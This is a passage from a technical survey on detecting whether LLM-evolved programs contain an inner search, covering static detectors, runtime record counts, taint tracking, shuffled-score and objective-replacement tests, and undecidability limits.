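| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.67 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.70 → 0.79 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.59 → 0.76 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.67 → 0.77 |

The paper states that recall fell by 4 to 5 percentage points for every model, but its table shows Llama's recall rising from 0.80 to 0.84. Whichever is right, F1 improved for all three models after renaming, probably because misleading names no longer caused false alarms. A method called `sort`, for example, may not use bubble sort.

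Evolved code can also contain misleading wording, such as the description of OpenEvolve's fixed-rule starting program. An analyst who asks a language model whether such code contains a search could first remove comments and rename variables, or could ask about both the original and altered versions and examine the programs for which the answer changes. The renaming test does not cover stronger disguises that alter the structure of the code.

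### Named algorithms and an open-ended family

The Java results all concern named algorithms with fairly settled forms. Inner search has no fixed form, since a hill climber, a genetic algorithm and an exhaustive listing of options share very little syntax. Evolved programs such as ShinkaEvolve's circle packer often mix several methods, so no single name describes them.

Some searches don't contain the comparison that the four steps rely on. Handwritten gradient descent can repeat the line `x = x - 0.01 * slope(x)` a thousand times and return `x`. Each step uses the slope of the objective to choose the next candidate, but the program never compares two scores. A detector would need a separate pattern for gradient descent, and that pattern would also match simulations that update a position from a speed.

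Correctly naming the algorithm a program uses can still leave it unclear whether the program is optimizing. The binary searches in the benchmark look up an item in a list, which few people would call optimization. But a circle-packing program could use the same halving method to find the largest radius at which its circles still fit. It would try possible radii and use the results to choose what to return.

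Adding more patterns helps only up to a point. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026), a survey of tools that turn machine code back into source code, notes that expert-written patterns need constant maintenance and can fail when the code varies substantially. *M3* (2020) reduces manual work by generating constraints from example code, such as a function that sums an array. But it can't generate a pattern for an unusual search unless someone supplies an example of one.

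An alternative is to ask a language model about roles instead of names. The model would have to identify the line that produces candidates, the number that scores them, the place where scores affect a choice and the variable that carries the result to the output. A data-flow tool could then check whether those parts are connected, which would expose some false alarms. The question would also cover gradient descent, since it doesn't require the program to compare two scores.

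The answers could also help human reviewers. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (Neumüller, Raschke and Tichy, 2025) reports an experiment with 56 participants in which labeling the algorithms in a program improved median comprehension scores by about 23% but didn't make people faster. Labeling the parts of a search might have a similar effect, but a wrong label could mislead a reviewer, so the method's accuracy would first need testing on generated programs that people had classified by hand.

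## Measuring improvement over iterations at run time

A recording of the running program depends much less than the four-step detector on how a search is written. A hill climber with unusual code still has to produce candidates and score them one after another, and its scores should improve more than chance can explain.

### Recording a trace

If the analyst already knows the objective-like function, recording a trace takes only a few lines:

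```python
trace = []

def logged(objective):
    def wrapper(candidate):
        saved = copy.deepcopy(candidate)
        score = objective(candidate)
        trace.append((saved, score))
        return score
    return wrapper

smallest_gap = logged(smallest_gap)
```

Every later call to `smallest_gap` adds a copy of the candidate and its score to the trace, and still returns its usual result to the program. The copy is needed because many programs move points in place. Without it, every entry could refer to the same list, and the trace would show the final arrangement 10,000 times.

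de Nobel, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *IOHexperimenter*, describe a ready-made tool of this kind. It connects optimization problems to the programs that solve them and lets the user choose how much detail to log. According to *Extensible Logging and Empirical Attainment Function for IOHexperimenter* (2021), it can also track an algorithm's own parameters. A log of a step size or a temperature that shrinks as scores improve would be a useful clue in itself.

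Wrapping is easiest when the evaluator supplies the objective, but many generated programs define their own, and the analyst may not know which function it is. The analyst can then log every function that returns a number and runs many times. Python's `sys.setprofile` can do this because it calls the analyst's code with the returned value whenever a Python function returns. In the hill climber, this rules out `nudge_one`, which returns an arrangement, but keeps `smallest_gap`. It would also keep a helper such as `distance(p, q)`, which with ten points could run 45 times per candidate. The arguments help to tell the two apart, since `distance` receives two points and `smallest_gap` receives a complete answer.

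Logging function return values with `sys.setprofile` misses a score that the program computes directly inside an `if` test, because no function returns it. To catch such scores, the analyst can rewrite the syntax tree so that every comparison logs the numbers on both sides. `sys.setprofile` also doesn't report the values that built-in and compiled functions return, so the analyst has to wrap any NumPy function that returns a score directly.

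### Why a rising best-so-far curve proves nothing

The best score so far never falls as a program runs more trials, whether or not the program is searching. If a die shows 2, 5, 1, 4, 6 and 3, the best so far is 2, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6. For a hill climber, a plot of the best score so far against the number of trials rises steeply and then levels off, but this curve alone is not convincing evidence of a search.

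A curve of the best value so far is informative only when compared with the number of new highs that chance would produce, because random numbers also produce many new highs early on and few later.

### Counting new records

Call a score a record if it beats every earlier score, and count the first score as a record too. Suppose that a program makes N independent random draws and that ties never happen. The kth score is a record if it is the largest of the first k. Each of those k scores is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability is 1/k. The expected number of records is therefore

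1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

For the random search among the eight test programs, N is 10,000 and the sum gives about 9.8 expected records. On average, about 5.2 of these come in the first 100 draws and 4.6 in the other 9,900. A million draws would produce only about 14.

Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2017), in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series*, point out that this result holds for every continuous distribution, so the analyst doesn't need to know the scores' distribution. Their variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 2.9 for 10,000 draws, so most random searches of that length will set between 4 and 16 records. Ties can only lower the expected number if a score that equals the old record doesn't count as a new one.

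A hill climber's count depends on its objective, so this example uses a simple one. *Average Convergence Rate of Evolutionary Algorithms* (He and Lin, 2015) analyzes a program that tries to turn a string of n bits into all ones. It flips one randomly chosen bit at a time and keeps the change only if the number of ones goes up. With k zeros left, each flip has a k/n chance of being an improvement.

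Suppose that the string has 2,000 bits and that half of them start as ones. Each trial has a 1 in 2,000 chance of fixing any particular zero, and the program never keeps a change that breaks a one. After 10,000 trials, the expected number of zeros left is

1,000 × (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 ≈ 6.7

After its starting score, the program therefore sets about 993 records, roughly 100 times as many as the random search. Its success rate drops from one trial in two at the start to about one in 300 at the end.

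Other hill climbers keep their success rate steadier. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) describes the one-fifth rule, which adjusts the step size so that a fifth of trials bring an improvement. At that rate, 10,000 trials would produce 2,000 records. *Linear Convergence on Positively Homogeneous Functions* (2013) shows that for one algorithm of this type, the long-run success rate is below a fifth whenever it converges, so the actual count should be somewhat lower.

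A program may also sample at random for a while and then start to climb. *Distribution-free changepoint detection tests based on the breaking of records* (Castillo-Mateo, 2021) offers a test for this kind of change and illustrates it with temperatures in Madrid. For each moment in a series, the test compares the number of records before and after it with the numbers the 1/k rule predicts. It then picks the moment where the two parts differ most. The test uses only the times of the records, so it would work on a program that only prints a line for each new best. Changes near the start or end of a series are harder to detect.

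### When the count misleads

A program can set many records without selecting anything. For example, if a simulation moves a particle at random and logs its position, each position is close to the last, so a particle that has just reached a new high is likely to reach another soon. Godrèche and colleagues give the expected number of records for such a random walk of N steps as about 2√(N/π), or 113 for 10,000 steps. The standard deviation is about 85, so much higher counts are common.

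Record lows help distinguish the bit-flipping program from a random walk. The program can set at most one new low after its starting score, because it never keeps a worse string and each trial string scores at most one point below the current one. A random walk sets as many lows as highs on average, but a single walk may drift mostly upward, so the analyst needs several runs. Castillo-Mateo also gives a version of his test that uses the number of record highs minus the number of record lows. For 10,000 independent draws, this difference averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 4.

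Counting new lows doesn't help with a fixed rule whose values always rise. The block-stacking program adds 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, so every partial sum is larger than the one before. For 1,000 blocks, it produces 1,000 record highs and no new lows.

| Sequence of 10,000 numbers | Expected records |
|---|---|
| Independent random draws | 9.8 |
| Random walk | 113 |
| Bit-flipping hill climber, 2,000 bits | About 994 |
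| Hill climber under the one-fifth rule | Somewhat below 2,000 |
| Running total of positive numbers | 10,000 |

The count also misses real searches. Random search matches the baseline by definition, and some hill climbers come close to it. *δ-exceedance records and random adaptive walks* (2016) considers a climber whose neighboring candidates have unrelated scores. The climber gets stuck after a number of improvements of order ln L, where L is the number of neighbors. With 2,000 neighbors, ln L is only 7.6.

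The No Free Lunch theorem gives a general reason for this. As *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) explains, all search algorithms that never repeat a candidate perform equally well when averaged over every possible objective. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) states that if the objective is random in this sense, the sequence of scores has the same distribution for every such algorithm. No statistic based on scores alone can then distinguish a hill climber from a random search. The record count works only because most real objectives have structure. For example, moving one point slightly usually changes the smallest gap only slightly.

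### Following scores as the program runs

A more direct test for feedback asks whether earlier scores influence later candidates. One way to find out is dynamic taint tracking, which Thakur (2024), in *Dynamic Taint Tracking using Partial Instrumentation for Java Applications*, defines as labeling variables and then following the labels as the program executes. His Java tool gives each variable a companion that holds its label and adds instructions to keep the labels up to date. To look for feedback, an analyst could use the method as follows:

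1. Label every number that the objective-like function returns.
2. Pass the label on whenever the program uses a labeled value to compute a new one.
3. Check each new candidate for labels when it reaches the objective-like function.

Tracking labeled values works well for handwritten gradient descent, which the four-step detector misses. If the analyst labels the results of `slope(x)`, the line `x = x - 0.01 * slope(x)` carries the label into the next candidate.

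Tainting that follows only data flow fails on the hill climber because `trial_score` affects later candidates only through an `if` test. The new value of `points` comes from `trial`, which `nudge_one` made without using that score. *A Framework for Analysis and Comparison of Dynamic Malware Analysis Tools* (2014) describes an extension called control-flow tainting, which also labels values that depend on the outcome of a labeled test. With it, `points` gets a label, which passes to the next candidate. In the random search, the label reaches `best` and the returned answer but no later candidate.

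Control-flow tainting can label candidates that a score influences only trivially (over-tainting). For example, if a program stops with an error when a score isn't a valid number, every later step depends on that test, so a strict tool labels all later candidates. Control-flow tainting can also miss real influence (under-tainting). When the hill climber rejects a trial, `points` keeps its old value because of the score, but no assignment takes place, so a simple tool adds no label.

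A taint label shows that a score reached a candidate but not how. *Scalable and Cost-effective Data Flow Analysis for Distributed Software* (2023) contrasts taint tracking with dynamic information flow analysis, which works out the full chain of dependencies between two points in a run. The chain would be more useful to a reviewer than the label, because the reviewer could see which line turns a score into a choice and dismiss a trivial link such as the error check.

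Tracking can be very slow. *The Taint Rabbit* (2020) cites a slowdown of about 30 times for Dytan, an earlier general-purpose tool, on the compression program gzip. If a program has a time limit, the analyst could compensate with a clock that runs 30 times slower. Thakur reduces the slowdown by using static analysis to find the methods between chosen starting and end points and tracking only those. To track feedback, the analyst would choose the score as the starting point and the next candidate as the end point.

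### Rerunning with shuffled scores

Another test for feedback requires no tracking inside the program, only a wrapper around the objective-like function. It has four steps:

1. Run the program with a fixed random seed and record the trace.
2. Shuffle the scores in the trace.
3. Run the program again with the same seed, but have the wrapper return the shuffled scores in order instead of the real ones.
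4. Compare the candidates in the two runs, and then compare the returned answers.

When its scores are shuffled, the random search tries the same 10,000 arrangements but almost certainly returns a different one. The hill climber's candidates start to differ soon after a shuffled score first changes a decision. Shuffling is better than making up numbers because the scores stay within their usual range, so a test such as `score > 0` succeeds about as often as before.

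The two runs must be identical in every other way. A program with a time limit needs an artificial clock that advances by a fixed amount per trial, and a parallel program needs a fixed order of execution. Random numbers can still cause a false alarm. If a random search breaks ties with a coin flip, each tie uses an extra random number and changes every later candidate, even though the scores don't guide the search.

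Scoring the second run's candidates with the real objective helps rule this out. With shuffled scores, the bit-flipping program accepts a trial only if its score is a new record, which by the harmonic formula happens at most about 9 times in 10,000 trials on average. The final string therefore differs from the starting one in only about nine bits and still has about 1,000 ones, compared with about 1,993 when the program uses real scores. A random search that sets bits by coin flip would do about equally well in both runs, because its candidates are random either way.

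The test also rules out sequences that only look like a search. A program that tries radii of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on may improve on its best score at every step, but it will try the same radii when the scores are shuffled.

On the eight test programs, this rerun should detect all three clear searches, including the random search that the record count misses. It should also flag greedy packing, because shuffling the priorities puts items in different bins and changes the room left for later items. These are predictions from reading the code, not measured results.

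Optimization researchers use a similar experiment for a different purpose. *Structural bias in population-based algorithms* (2014) replaces the objective with uniform random noise to separate the objective's effects from the algorithm's own bias. *Infeasibility and structural bias in Differential Evolution* (2019) defines the replacement as f₀(x) = Uniform(0, 1) and runs the algorithm on it many times. An unbiased algorithm's final answers should spread evenly over the whole range, so clusters show bias. According to *Structural bias in multi-objective optimisation* (2026), early studies judged the spread only by looking at plots.

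Such a preference can distort the results of the shuffled-score test. A program that drifts toward the center of the range regardless of its scores will seem to improve without feedback if the best answer is there. The bias studies start from known optimizers, so they don't show how often the test would correctly separate programs that search from programs that don't.

### Measures from the LLaMEA behavior study

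The most detailed published traces of generated optimizers come from LLaMEA, which evolves complete search procedures. In *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery*, van Stein, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared six configurations of LLaMEA's outer loop, all with OpenAI's o4-mini as the language model. The configurations differed in how they prompted the model for changes and how they chose which programs to keep. Each configuration had five runs of 100 generated programs, for a total of 3,000 programs across all six.

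The programs had to minimize ten standard test functions of five variables, with each variable between −5 and 5. Each program could evaluate a function up to 10,000 times per run, and IOHexperimenter logged every evaluation. Van Stein and colleagues took their main measures of behavior from these logs, though they also measured features of the code.

The exploration percentage compares the spread of recent candidates with that of random points. It takes three steps:

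1. Divide the trace into chunks of consecutive candidates, and find the average distance D between pairs of candidates in each chunk.
2. Divide D by D_rand = w·√(d/6), the approximate distance between two random points, where w is the average width of the range and d the number of variables. Here D_rand is 10 × √(5/6), or about 9.13.
3. Multiply by 100, cap the result at 100, and average over all chunks.

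If the candidates in a chunk are 0.9 apart on average, the chunk scores about 10%. Uniform random search would score about 96%, because the formula slightly overestimates the true average distance.

The table gives the formulas for the other measures, where xₜ is the candidate in trial t, bₜ is the best candidate up to then, eₜ is the error (the gap between the score and the known optimum), and N is the number of trials. The last column gives calculated values for a random search with 10,000 trials, not results from the study.

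| Measure | Formula | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to best | Average of ‖xₜ − bₜ‖ over all trials | Large, since candidates don't gather around the best |
| Convergence rate | (e_N/e₀)^(1/N) | Just below 1, using the best error so far |
| Success rate | Trials that beat the best so far, divided by N | About 0.1% |
| Longest streak without improvement | Largest number of consecutive trials with no new best | Usually thousands |

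A random search can go many trials without improving. The best of 10,000 random draws is equally likely to fall in either half, so the search has an even chance of finding nothing better in its last 5,000 trials.

The convergence rate is easy to misread because smaller values mean faster progress. If the error falls from 100 to 0.01 over 10,000 trials, for example, the rate is 0.9991. He and Lin, whose work van Stein and colleagues follow, subtract this number from 1, so larger values mean faster progress in their version. If the rate is calculated from the best error so far, it has the same weakness as the best-so-far curve, because it can never exceed 1, even for a program that guesses at random. The rate also requires a known optimum, which open mathematical problems usually lack, though He and Lin offer an alternative for that case.

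Slow convergence doesn't rule out a search either. *Average Convergence Rate of Evolutionary Algorithms II* (Chen and He, 2018) compares two hill climbers on the function x² + y². The first always drew its steps from the same distribution, and the second took smaller steps as it approached the optimum. By He and Lin's version of the convergence rate, the first slowed from 0.10 after one trial to 0.04 after 401, while the second sped up from 0.28 to 0.51. Chen and He also prove that the rate tends to zero for searches like the first.

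### What separated strong optimizers from weak ones

van Stein and colleagues found that the strongest programs had a low exploration percentage and a short distance between each candidate and its nearest neighbor. In other words, they made small moves in promising areas. They also converged faster and stagnated less. The low exploration percentage was fairly consistent across the ten functions, while some other measures varied with the function.

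Distance to best was strongly correlated with the exploration percentage, so the two are not independent evidence. Faster convergence among strong programs is also unsurprising, because programs that find good answers early get higher performance scores.

The evidence on success rate is less consistent. van Stein and colleagues say the strong programs had a relatively low success chance of 0.1, but they also blame a low success rate for the poor results of a configuration that always asked for something new. The 0.1 may not be a raw rate, because their plots use normalized values. A raw rate of 0.1 would mean about 1,000 records in 10,000 trials, far above the random baseline. They also advise caution because each configuration had only five runs and the problems had only five variables.

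Every program in the study was meant to be an optimizer, so the study doesn't measure detection. It included no fixed rules or simulations that a detector could mistake for optimizers. The profile of a strong optimizer also wouldn't be a reliable test, because a random walk with tiny steps has a low exploration percentage and close neighbors too, and a program that scores the same point 10,000 times has an exploration percentage of zero.

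### Searches that leave no trace

A trace can easily miss a search that runs on only a few inputs. If a program searches on one input in 50 and the analyst tests 20 at random, the chance that none of them triggers the search is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Recording which lines ran is more efficient than adding random inputs, because it shows which branches no input has reached. The analyst can then examine those branches statically or choose inputs that reach them.

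Searches inside compiled libraries also may not appear in the log. The library minimizer is easy to trace because SciPy repeatedly calls the program's own `energy` function. The grid search `grid[np.argmin(energy(grid))]` is harder to trace because it calls `energy` once and gets back an array of a million scores, which a log of functions that return single numbers would not record. A linear-programming solver such as HiGHS takes a list of coefficients and returns a finished solution without calling a Python objective.

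Taint tracking can follow values through compiled code. *The Taint Rabbit* uses dynamic binary instrumentation, which adds tracking instructions to machine code as it runs. For known libraries, logging the call to the solver is usually simpler, although the trace won't include the solver's candidates.

### False alarms from testing many functions

Logging every numerical function can produce false alarms by chance. Suppose a program calls 200 such functions 10,000 times each, and all of them return independent random numbers. Each function has about a 3% chance of producing at least 16 records, so a detector that flags 16 or more would raise about six false alarms.

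A stricter threshold of 22 records reduces the expected number of false alarms across all 200 functions to about 0.04, since the chance of at least 22 records is about 0.02% per function. The bit-flipping program, with nearly 1,000 records, would still exceed this threshold, but a hill climber that tries only 20 candidates can't reach it. The threshold therefore has to depend on the number of calls, and in very short traces even a record on every call may not be enough to rule out chance.

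A stricter threshold protects only against false positives caused by chance. Ordinary programs contain many numbers that rise for other reasons, such as running totals, line counters and elapsed times. If the hill climber measured time with a separate function, `elapsed()`, that function would set a record on nearly every call and pass any threshold. The shuffled rerun would reveal this false positive, because shuffling the times can affect when the hill climber stops but not which candidates it tries before then.

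## Changing the budget or the objective and comparing outputs

Shuffling a program's scores shows whether they affect which candidates it tries next. Two other experiments compare only the answers the program returns, so they need no record of candidates. In the first, an analyst gives the program more time or more scoring calls and checks whether its answer improves. In the second, the analyst replaces the suspected objective and checks whether the program's answer now scores well on the new objective.

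### Larger and smaller budgets

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that can be interrupted at any point and still return a result, whose value depends on the running time. Dean and Boddy were studying planning problems in which the time available for a response varies, so they needed algorithms that give the best answer possible in that time. An algorithm's performance profile is the quality of its result as a function of running time.

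A budget test measures a generated program's performance profile, which is how the quality of its output changes with the time it is given. For example, an analyst could allow 10 and then 1,000 seconds for the 100-second search programs that Georgiev and colleagues describe. A fixed rule or a stored table does no better with extra time once it has had enough to finish.

The budgets need to be far apart, because a real search may not improve when its budget only doubles. If the random search gets 20,000 draws instead of 10,000, with the same random seed, it has a 50% chance of returning the same arrangement. With 1,000,000 draws, the chance drops to 1%.

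It is better to vary the budget by changing the time limit that the program receives than by stopping the program early. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein distinguished interruptible algorithms, which can stop at any moment, from contract algorithms, which receive their time limit in advance. Simulated annealing is often a contract algorithm because its cooling schedule depends on the total time. Halfway through, it may still be accepting many worse arrangements, so its current answer can be poor even if a run planned for half the time would have done well.

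### Metering the scoring calls

Limiting the number of scoring calls keeps the budget the same across machines, whereas a time limit allows more trials on a faster one. The analyst wraps the objective-like function in code that counts calls and, after a set number, returns the worst possible score. With a limit of 1,000, the random search still makes 10,000 draws but returns the best of the first 1,000. To test a budget above 10,000, the analyst has to raise the number of draws in the loop.

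The wrapper shouldn't save the best candidate and return it as the program's answer. If it did, the wrapper would be selecting the answer, and any program that scored many candidates would seem to improve as its budget grew.

*RadonBench* meters its evolved programs in this way. The programs must find sets of points with integer coordinates that have no integral Radon points. An integral Radon point is a point with integer coordinates for which the set can be split into two groups whose convex hulls both contain it. (A convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains a group of points.) The function `find_rps` lists a set's integral Radon points, so an empty list means success for a set in convex position.

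Once a program has used its 1,000 calls to `find_rps`, the wrapper returns a nonempty placeholder, because an empty list would make an unchecked set look like a success. The evaluator lifts this limit before it rescores the program's answers, so its own calls don't count. Every program starts with the same random seed, which would make reruns with different limits easy to compare.

All 40 generated programs, 20 for three dimensions and 20 for four, used exactly 1,000 calls. Each returned 32 sets, the maximum, and checking each set once takes only 32 calls, so the other 968 must have gone to sets that the program didn't return or to repeated checks. This strongly suggests inner search, though a program could also make the calls and ignore the results.

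Because calls are capped at 1,000, the call count is the same for a program that would otherwise make 1,001 calls and one that would make a million. Checks for convex position don't count toward the cap, so a program can also screen any number of sets without raising its count. *RadonBench* tested only one cap, which gives a single point on each program's performance profile. Rerunning the programs with caps of 100 and 10,000 calls would show whether extra calls improve their answers.

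A greedy local search in the same benchmark shows how a real search can fail the budget test. It moves one point at a time by at most one unit in each coordinate and accepts a move only if the number of Radon points falls. It stops after 100 passes over the points, or earlier if a full pass improves nothing. In three dimensions, the median number of Radon points fell from 10 to 4 across 1,000 starts, but no run reached zero. Raising the pass limit does not change the result once such a search has stalled, because the next pass would try the same moves and reject them again. Lowering the limit is more informative, since stopping after one pass would usually give a worse answer.

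### Replacing the objective

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed changing a search's objective as a way to correct an AI system. The proposal assumes that a trained system contains both a general-purpose search whose objective can be changed and an internal concept of something its designers want, such as the user's intention. With good enough tools for understanding the system, people could find both and make the concept the search's objective. Wentworth claimed that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained system pursues a different objective from the one its designers trained it on. He acknowledged that someone would still have to choose the right objective, and that either assumption could be false.

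If replacing the objective function `smallest_gap` with another function makes a generated program return answers that score well on the new one, the program probably contains a search. The replacement is much easier in source code than in a neural network, because the analyst only has to redefine a function.

One objection to Wentworth's proposal, which also affects the test, is that a program's search may rely on shortcuts that work for only one goal. A reader commenting on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with specialized shortcuts for winning. If its goal were to have as many pawns as possible instead, those shortcuts and its table of solved endgames would be useless. Another reader made a similar point about A*, a path-finding algorithm that uses shortcuts to decide where to look next. Wentworth replied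 to that reader that such shortcuts tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to almost any destination.

An evolved program may combine code that suits only one objective, such as a circle packer's starting layout, with code that works for many, such as its routine for small random moves. After changing the objective, an analyst should therefore compare the program's new answer with its original one, scoring both by the new objective. Comparing the new answer with the best known one would be too strict a test.

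### A causal definition of agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its formal definition of an agent on the same idea. An agent is a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right but slips the other way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

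0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, the probability that it finds the cheese is 0.30. When the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn about the change, the mouse starts to choose left. A mechanical toy that always goes right would do equally well at first but wouldn't adapt.

The change has to reach the program, just as the mouse has to be able to learn about it. The hill climber uses its own `smallest_gap`, so changing only the evaluator outside the program doesn't affect its answer. The analyst has to replace the function that the program calls.

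Kenton and colleagues also show how to separate a goal from a means to it. The mouse adapts to changes in how slippery the ice is only because its position affects its chance of getting the cheese. If position no longer affects that chance, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. The same method can identify the objective in code. If `smallest_gap` calls a helper, `distance(p, q)`, changing either function affects the hill climber's answer. But if the analyst first replaces `smallest_gap` with a score that ignores distances, changing `distance` has no effect, which shows that `distance` matters only as part of the objective.

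The paper proves that the method correctly identifies agents' decisions and goals under several assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally. A hill climber that gets stuck at a local optimum breaks this assumption, so the proof doesn't cover generated programs. A program can also adapt without searching. For example, a toy program with the fixed rule "choose the side where the cheese usually is" would adapt to moved cheese without trying any candidates.

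An analyst can largely exclude such rules by supplying the new objective as a function that the program can call but not read, so that the program can get information about the objective only by scoring candidates. An answer might still score well on the new objective by chance, so the analyst can run the program once with that objective and once with its negative, since no single answer can score high on both.

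### The hill climber with numbers

Suppose the hill climber places five points in a unit square. The best arrangement for `smallest_gap` has four points in the corners and one in the center, with a smallest gap of about 0.707. The new objective is the sum of the points' horizontal coordinates. This sum is 5 when every point is on the right-hand edge and averages 2.5 for random arrangements. The corners-and-center arrangement also scores 2.5.

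Let `nudge_one` pick a point at random and shift each of its coordinates by up to 0.01 in either direction, without letting it leave the square. Half the shifts move the point right, by 0.005 on average, and the program accepts only those. The chosen point therefore moves right by an average of 0.0025 per trial. Each point is the chosen one in a fifth of the trials, so it moves right by about 0.0005 per trial until it reaches the edge. After t trials, with s = 0.0005t, the average total is about

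5 × (½ + s − s²/2)

until s reaches 1, at 2,000 trials. For the random search with N draws, the average shortfall from 5 is about 0.92 × (120/N)^(1/5). Halving that shortfall takes 32 times as many draws.

| Trials | Hill climber | Random search | Stored table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

These averages are calculated, not measured. The new objective and a larger budget each change the output of both searches, but neither changes the stored table's output. If the new objective were negated, the hill climber would move all five points to the left edge, where their coordinates sum to 0.

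### Expected results for the eight test programs

The table gives predictions from reading the code.

| Program | Larger budget | New objective |
|---|---|---|
| Closed formula | No change | Nothing to replace |
| Stored table | No change | Nothing to replace |
| Minimum of a fixed list | No change | Returns the best of the ten by the new objective |
| Newton's method | Improves until the error is small enough | Doesn't adapt and may never stop |
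| Greedy bin packing | No change | Each placement follows the new priority |
| Random search | Improves slowly | Good by the new objective |
| Hill climber | Improves until it gets stuck | Good by the new objective |
| Library minimizer | Improves until it converges | Good by the new objective if that is smooth |

Only the three clear searches pass both tests. The borderline programs pass at most one, or pass in a limited sense. For example, if the new objective for the fixed list is closeness to 40, the program returns 38, but it can never return 40 because 40 isn't on its list. Reversing the priority in greedy packing puts each item in the emptiest bin, so every item gets its own bin. The analyst can't give the greedy program a new objective for whole packings, because its code never scores a whole packing.

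### When the two tests mislead

Improvement with a larger budget is weak evidence of search by itself, because some programs improve without ever comparing candidates and keeping the better one. Newton's method for the square root of 2 has an error of 0.086 when limited to one update, 0.0025 with two and about 0.000002 with three. A Monte Carlo program can estimate π by drawing random points in a square and counting how many land inside a circle. Its typical error is about 0.016 with 10,000 points and about 0.0016 with a million.

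Replacing the objective usually exposes these cases, but the analyst has to check more than whether the output changes. If the circle becomes a triangle, the Monte Carlo program returns a different number because it is estimating a different area, not because it has found a point or shape that scores well.

An objective that is part of the update rule can't be replaced separately. The line `x = x - 0.02 * (x - 3)` performs gradient descent on (x − 3)², but that expression doesn't appear in the program. Newton's method for square roots has the same problem. If the analyst changes the `while` condition to look for a cube root, the update still leads to the square root. For a = 2, the estimate settles near 1.414, whose cube is about 2.83, so the loop never ends. In such cases, the analyst should record that the replacement test doesn't apply, since failing it is not evidence against search.

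A search can also fail because the new scores are on a different scale. Suppose simulated annealing runs at a temperature of 0.01 and considers a candidate that is worse by 0.01. It accepts the candidate with probability e⁻¹, or about 37%. If the new scores are 100 times larger, a comparable loss is 1 and the probability is e⁻¹⁰⁰, effectively zero. If the new scores are 100 times smaller, the probability is about 99%, and the program moves almost at random. Rescaling the new objective so that its scores vary about as much as the old ones reduces this problem.

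Some programs select from a few candidates that are already good. The commenter who brought up A* on Wentworth's post also suggested that an AI system might consider only ten plans, with most of the optimization in how it generated them. An evolved program could similarly build ten symmetric layouts by fixed rules and return the best. Given a new objective, it might choose a different layout, but all ten could score poorly. The replacement test would then miss the small selection step unless the analyst also checked whether the program had chosen the best of the ten under the new objective.

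The stored table's output doesn't change in either test, even though an earlier search found its coordinates. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different one. Their definition counts the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Likewise, the table together with the outer loop that produced it does respond to a new objective. An analyst could confirm this by changing the evaluator and rerunning the outer loop, though that would take far more compute than rerunning one program.

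## What no detector can do

Each check described so far misses some searches or flags some programs that don't search. Better tools could remove many of these errors, but not all. The limits come from undecidability, the fact that a search and a stored table can return the same answers, and cryptographic methods for disguising code. Each limit depends on assumptions that may not hold for ordinary generated programs.

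### Rice's theorem and its extensions

The best-known limit on program analysis is Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program returns for each input, such as "returns zero for some input". Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, call these semantic properties. If some programs have a semantic property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

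Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to "contains an inner search" because that isn't a semantic property. With a fixed random seed, the random search among the eight test programs returns the same points as a lookup table of its results, though the table does no searching.

In *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, Asperti (2008) extended the theorem to some properties of how a program computes. He considered sets of programs defined by both their outputs and how fast their running time grows, and proved that no algorithm can decide membership in such a set unless the set is trivial. No algorithm can therefore decide in general whether a program runs in polynomial time. An inner search that tries every combination of yes-or-no choices takes twice as long with each added choice. Analysts cannot always detect exhaustive search by this growth, because no method can measure it for all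 programs.

Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022) give a sorting example in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*. Insertion sort and merge sort return the same list, but insertion sort's running time grows like n² and merge sort's like n log n. No algorithm can pick out exactly the programs that sort in time proportional to n log n.

Their general theorem covers any description of a program's behavior that meets two conditions. Roughly, there must be an interpreter that can run any program without changing its description. There must also be a mechanical way to combine a program that computes a value with a second program that uses it, so that the combination has the same description as the second program run on that value.

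Baldan and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover some simple descriptions of programs. Their example is the number of variables a program uses on a given input, which always exists, even when the first of the two combined programs never finishes and the second never receives a value. A label that is 1 when a program searches on an input and 0 when it doesn't also always exists, so the theorem doesn't cover it in that form.

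### A direct proof

A direct proof avoids these conditions. Let M be any program that takes no input, and consider this one:

```python
def suspect(n):
    simulate(M)          # returns only if M halts
    return climb(n)      # the hill climber
```

Suppose that a perfect detector existed, one that could always tell whether a program ever runs an inner search.

1. If M halts, the simulation ends and the hill climber starts, so the detector answers yes.
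2. If M runs forever, the hill climber never starts, so the detector answers no.
3. The detector's answer therefore shows whether M halts.
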